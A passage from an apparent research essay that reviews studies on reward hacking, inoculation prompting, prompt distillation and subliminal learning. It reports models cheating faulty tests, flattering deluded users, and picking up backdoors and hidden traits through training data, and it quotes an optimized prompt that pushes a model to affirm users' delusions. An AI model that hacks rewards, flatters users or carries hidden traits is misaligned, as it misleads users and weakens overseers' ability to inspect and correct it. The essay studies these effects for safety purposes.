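| With inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| With PPR | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

PPR removed almost all the cheating and kept the improvement in accuracy. The general penalty, which kept the model close to its original behaviour under the training prompt, also prevented cheating but lost much of that improvement. PPR's rate of correct solutions was three to five points higher, on 150 problems with three training runs for each method.

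However, PPR also stopped the cheating under the training prompt, where the penalty doesn't apply. If PPR only kept behaviour from spreading, the model should have continued to cheat there, as the fine-tuned models did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so there was no cheating for the reward to reinforce. That makes PPR more useful in practice, but this result therefore provides little evidence about whether behaviour spreads through a shared persona.

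A developer distilling a prompt can't use PPR in this form, because distillation is meant to change what the model does without the prompt. The penalty could instead help preserve the model's behaviour under other system prompts, such as those of operators who don't want the new persona.

### Overriding a trained default

Zhao and colleagues also ran a small override test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then added a safety prompt, which told the model to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, or a malicious prompt, which told it to accept everything. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests accepted:

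| System prompt | Original model | Trained to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Safety | 0 | 26.2 |
| Malicious | 76.1 | 100 |

The safety prompt overrode most of the training, but the trained model still accepted about a quarter of the requests. The original model's refusals were about as persistent, since it still refused 23.9% of requests under the malicious prompt.

When acceptance comes from a malicious prompt, an operator can replace that prompt with the safety prompt and get the original model's acceptance rate of 0%. Adding the safety prompt to the trained model gives a rate of 26.2%, so the behaviour is harder to remove once it is in the weights. The researchers didn't test how a prompted behaviour responds to a contradiction by putting both prompts into one input. Both prompts also restricted the model to one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the test didn't measure whether it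 would go on to provide harmful help.

OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. If its instruction not to mention creatures worked about as well as the safety prompt did here, the model would still have mentioned them sometimes.

### Other explanations

Kwon and colleagues predict which prompts will bring back an inoculated behaviour by comparing each prompt's hidden states with those from the training context, rather than those from the default persona. For misalignment, this similarity had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 with the strength of the effect in two Qwen models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for textual similarity between prompts. They chose the layer with the highest correlation, which somewhat inflates the hidden-state figures.

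The two accounts give the same prediction when the test prompt is the default, because in both the behaviour depends on how close the training prompt is to the default. Their predictions differ for a behaviour learned near the default and tested under a remote character. The behaviour should fade if similarity to the training context is what matters, but persist if the default persona is shared. Zhao's results for reward hacking support the shared persona. Qwen models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" cheated 69.0% of the time with that prompt and 69.5% on average with others, including a noir detective and an amnesiac. The goblins did fade, from 56% to 39%, so similarity may matter more for style.

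Dubiński and colleagues think models learn general behaviours and behaviours tied to particular cues at the same time. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as Python strings. That cue has no obvious connection to a persona. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, and they leave open whether persona distance matters for contexts that build up over a conversation or come from a document.

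Under the playful mentor prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The prompt's distance from the default was the same each time, so the difference must come from the behaviours. Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation, which is based on surprise, can account for this difference, because a playful prompt makes a goblin less surprising than a rigged programming test, and the model had written the goblin answers under that same playful description. The behaviours also had different starting rates, though, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

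Africa and Holmes cite a simpler view, from Riché and Warncke, that any fixed training prompt produces part of the effect of inoculation. In Zhao and colleagues' results from Llama models trained on risky financial advice, when the system prompt was a meaningless number or code, misalignment was only 8 to 11 points more common under that prompt than under others. When the prompt described a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, the difference was 39 points. The homunculus prompt's distinct persona explains why it confined the behaviour so much better than a number did. Surprise doesn't obviously explain this, because the prompt contains nothing about bad advice.

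## Whether the prompt is a reliable record of what the weights learned

OpenAI's goblins came from a reward, and nobody could have predicted them from the published parts of the Nerdy prompt. Advice String Distillation, proposed in August 2026, would keep such rewards from updating the weights directly. Developers would search for prompts that raise a model's scores, read and edit them, and then distil them into the model. Each change to the weights would come with a text from which a person could predict roughly what the change would do.

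### Advice String Distillation

The proposal is meant as a replacement for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the ones it marks as correct. This training has made models much better at programming and at long chains of reasoning. But if the check is faulty, or if only cheating can pass it, training reinforces cheating.

Advice String Distillation uses the same tasks and checks for a different purpose. A language model writes variations on a prompt, or "advice string", and keeps the ones that score best. People veto or rewrite any that look harmful. On-policy distillation then trains the effect of each string into the weights. Leaving the strings in the prompt would be impractical because each kind of task needs its own, and there may be thousands of strings.

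The proposal's example is a cheat sheet from a competition set by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which a model must decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. The leading entry is a long list of numbered rules. Some are valid arguments, while others are labelled as heuristics and reject an implication because of, for example, how often a variable occurs. A reader can tell which are which, but nobody could tell this from the weights of a model trained with rewards. However, even a mathematician would struggle to predict how putting all these rules into the weights would change the model's answers on other subjects.

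The proposal concedes that a developer could add a weak reward back in, since the student is writing answers to the tasks anyway. It compares setting the strength of this reward to bringing together the halves of a plutonium core. A simplified loss shows why:

$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\,R(x,y)$$

Here R is the reward and λ its strength. The student that minimizes this loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

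$$p_T(y\mid c,x)\,e^{\lambda R(x,y)}$$

Suppose that on some hard tasks the prompted teacher exploits a faulty check in one answer out of 1,000, and only those answers earn the reward of 1. The student would then exploit the check 0.7% of the time at λ = 2 and 52% of the time at λ = 7, although the advice string would be the same in both cases.

### Prompts that describe the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested the first half of this idea, the search for readable prompts, with an existing optimizer called GEPA. In each round, a small model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) attempts some tasks with a candidate prompt. A stronger model then reads the answers and their scores and rewrites the prompt, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better.

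The researchers built three settings with faulty rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by following it. In another, the model earned the reward by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but had to answer sceptical users sensibly. In the third, it had to criticize its own word puzzles, and honest criticism tended to lower its score.

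When a prompt made the model cheat frequently, it usually described how to cheat. Biddulph's post on the same work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), reproduces one that sorts users into sceptics and believers, and tells the model to treat believers' suspicion as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge". Models trained with reinforcement learning also cheated, but their chains of thought mentioned it less consistently. After a language model deleted the instructions to cheat, the prompted model cheated less and did better by the researchers' intended standard.

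This is good evidence that a search can produce prompts that people can read and correct. It is less clear how well reading would work for someone who didn't know what to look for, because the researchers told the editing model which exploit to remove. In most runs, they also told the optimizer to look for exploits, since the models writing the prompts had seemed reluctant to suggest them. In two of the three settings, no prompt matched the score from reinforcement learning, although GEPA used far fewer attempts at the tasks.

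Biddulph and Carroll also found cases where the prompt was an incomplete record. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model hardly ever criticized itself whatever its prompt, so the optimizer gained nothing by mentioning the exploit. A developer who distils many strings in sequence, as in prompt pursuit, can run into the same problem. Each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so a habit already in the weights may never appear in a later string. In a few of Biddulph and Carroll's other cases, the editing model removed the main description of the cheating but left phrases that still caused some of it.

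In these experiments, the prompt stayed in the model's input. One reader of Biddulph's post suggested distilling the edited prompt into the weights to save computation, which would turn the method into Advice String Distillation. The researchers didn't try this, so their results don't show whether the student model would learn only what the edited prompt describes.

### Honest answers from a dishonest prompt

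Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, give a reason to doubt that the prompt reliably records what the weights learned. They had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by handling the wrong case separately, which they counted as a hack. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant handling a case separately, and the model hacked 28% of the time.

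The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem to find one that wasn't a hack, filtered the results with a language model, and checked many by hand, removing two or three hacks the filter had missed. That left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them, a form of context distillation they call re-contextualization.

On new problems of the same kind, the student hacked significantly more often than the original model, even though every training answer was honest. When a control model was trained on the same answers with the prompt left in, it hacked less often than it had before training.

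The probable cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the faulty tests, then wrote the correct function. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the student learned to think about hacking, and that this outweighed the example of not hacking.

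The same 146 answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. The explanation can account for both results, as these invented figures show:

| | Reasoning dwells on tests | Hacks when it does | Hacks otherwise | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely dwells on tests | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Model that usually does | 90% | 40% | 5% | 36.5% |
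| Either model after training | 50% | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |

Training makes hacking less likely after any given line of reasoning, because the examples are honest. But it also moves the amount of suspicious reasoning towards the level in the data, which raises it for the first model and lowers it for the second.

In every model tested, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. This suggests the effect doesn't depend on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, although such a signal may have added to the effect in that model. Training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would be a better test. Several readers suggested this, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable.

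They also report that training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt. One reader called this comparison misleading, since a model trained with the prompt can learn to hack only when prompted to. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the main result. The experiment does, however, cover only one kind of programming task and a small dataset.

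This result is more encouraging for Advice String Distillation than it first looks, because the system prompt was a better guide than the final programs to what the weights learned. Someone who read the prompt would have correctly expected the GPT-4o-mini student to hack more, while someone who checked only the final programs would have expected it to hack less.

The experiment shows that a developer should edit the prompt before generating the training answers. If a search produces a prompt that encourages cheating, deleting that instruction and generating new answers should remove most of its effect. Keeping the old answers and filtering out the cheats may not, because the instruction also influenced the reasoning in the remaining answers.

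### Subliminal learning

A prompt can also affect text that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without the prompt. The student often came to prefer the same animal. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning, and with teachers fine-tuned to have the preference.

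If the pool of questions used for context distillation is unrelated to the prompt, the student may not learn what the prompt says. In the dosing example, a pool without doctors gave the student no information about an exemption for doctors. But subliminal learning shows that a student can sometimes pick up simpler dispositions from unrelated questions, because these dispositions can slightly change the teacher's answers to any question.

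The transfer mostly works only when the student and the teacher start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They compared a model's hidden states h with the trait prompt s and with a neutral prompt s₀, and averaged the difference over many inputs:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s,x)-h(s_0,x)\big]$$

Adding the vector v to an unprompted model's hidden states largely reproduced the prompt's effect, including its effect on the numbers. Training then changed the student along a similar direction. When the researchers undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

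On this account, the vector for loving cats also influences which digits the model chooses, in a way that depends on its weights. A student with the same weights can predict those digits better by adopting the vector, and so it also acquires the preference for cats. Another model represents cats differently, so learning to predict the digits doesn't give it that preference.

The vector also helps predict which prompts will leak. Across 16 animals, the better v worked when added directly to the model, the more the student's preference changed (a rank correlation of about 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B). For four animals whose vectors had no effect, the preference didn't transfer at all. A rule with exceptions is hard to express as one vector, so a dosing prompt might leak general caution into unrelated training, but probably not its exemption for doctors.

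### When the transfer fails

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's system prompt. The table shows the percentage of the time that students trained with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

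| Student's prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| None | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

Context distillation usually trains and uses the student with no system prompt, and in that condition the rate was 16.0% rather than 95.7%. This was only about three points higher than for students trained under the other two prompts. With a rank-8 adapter, the rate reached 19.9%.

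Blank and colleagues likewise found that traits passed subliminally only with low-rank training. Prompt baking trains a LoRA adapter, so it may be more prone to leakage than the on-policy experiments that updated every weight. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these findings don't show what happened in Cloud and colleagues' experiments on GPT models or in the perfect-labels experiment.

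Leakage is a mild problem when somebody has read the prompt, because a person who reads "you love wolves" can correctly predict that the student will love wolves. It is more serious when the student learns a trait the prompt doesn't state. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a trait related to the one in the teacher's prompt. In tests with 30 favourite colours, the related colour could gain more than the prompted one.

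If a trait comes from the teacher's own weights, no prompt describes it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), teachers passed on skills and a backdoor (a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Students trained only on numbers tried to cheat at a game in 58.3% of episodes. On a letter-counting task, the best transfer gave 59.8% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for the best steering vector and 27.3% for the original model.

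Advice String Distillation avoids most of this danger if the teacher is the current model with a string added. The teacher and student then have the same weights, so the string is the only difference between them. A developer who used a separately trained teacher from the same base model would lose that protection, because the string would account for only part of the difference.

### Reading a prompt, a reward or the data

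A fair assessment of Advice String Distillation compares it with the methods it would replace, and rewards can also transmit hidden preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on their own answers, each scored once by a judge model. The judge's hidden preference reached the students through the scores. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference came from a different model than the students. A developer who replaced distillation with a judge from the students' own model would therefore still have the problem of hidden transfer, and would no longer have a written prompt to inspect.

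Reading the training data is often a poor substitute for reading a prompt. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. Their automated search found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, covering eight behaviours. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a frontier model did so in 86%.

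Two of their four search methods began with a teacher whose system prompt stated the behaviour. One of these took ordinary training examples and kept those for which the prompt most increased

$$\log p(y\mid c,x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Existing answers that the prompt made slightly more likely were enough to teach the behaviour, so nobody needed to write anything about it. In these cases, human readers could have identified the behaviour at once from the teacher's prompt. But Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues selected datasets that were hard to interpret and had the intended effect, so this doesn't show that prompts are generally a reliable record of what the weights learned.

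Developers can also measure leakage. Before training, they can compute v for an advice string, add it to the model and look for unexpected changes, as the results of Blank and colleagues suggest. After training, they can compare the student with a control student whose teacher had a neutral prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions work that recovers a teacher's hidden trait from its data by optimizing a prompt. If the recovered prompt differed from the advice string, the developer would have reason to investigate further.

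Preventing leakage is harder. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to stop a student from learning a trait require the developer to know what the trait is. An advice string identifies the traits it mentions, but it doesn't help with unexpected side effects. A string can also raise scores for reasons its reader misunderstands, much as the cheese conversations fitted two different values.

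### An experiment that would decide the question

The existing studies test either whether people can interpret optimized prompts or whether data has hidden effects. To test directly whether a prompt is a reliable record of what the weights learned, researchers could ask people to predict the effect of distilling a particular prompt, then distil it and check the predictions.

Researchers could search for a few hundred advice strings on varied tasks, edit out any exploits, and distil each string into a fresh copy of the same model, with several training runs per string. They would also train copies to similar scores with reinforcement learning. Three groups of readers would then predict, before seeing any results, how often the trained model would cheat, flatter users, refuse harmless requests and so on. One group would get the edited string, another the code for the reward, and the third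 a sample of the training answers. The predictions should also cover behaviours with no obvious connection to the task, because leakage would show up there.

The researchers would need to test the prompted model as well, to find out why a prediction failed. Let r be a reader's prediction for some behaviour, b_c its rate in the prompted model and b_s its rate in the student. The error is then

$$r-b_s=(r-b_c)+(b_c-b_s)$$

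The first part is the reader's mistake about what the prompt does, which clearer prompts or better readers might reduce. The second is the change that distillation introduced. If that change were large and varied from run to run, the prompt would not be a reliable record of what the weights learned, however carefully someone read it.

The proposal would pass if readers of the strings predicted the students' behaviour clearly better than readers of the reward code predicted the reinforcement-learning models' behaviour, including on unrelated behaviours. Testing this would take a fairly large study. If readers only had to say whether a behaviour would increase, the study would need about 230 independent predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 63% accuracy.

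Repeating the distillation with a small reward added, then larger ones, would also test the proposal's concession. The readers' predictions would stay the same because the prompt doesn't change, so any rise in their errors would show how much of the update the prompt no longer describes.
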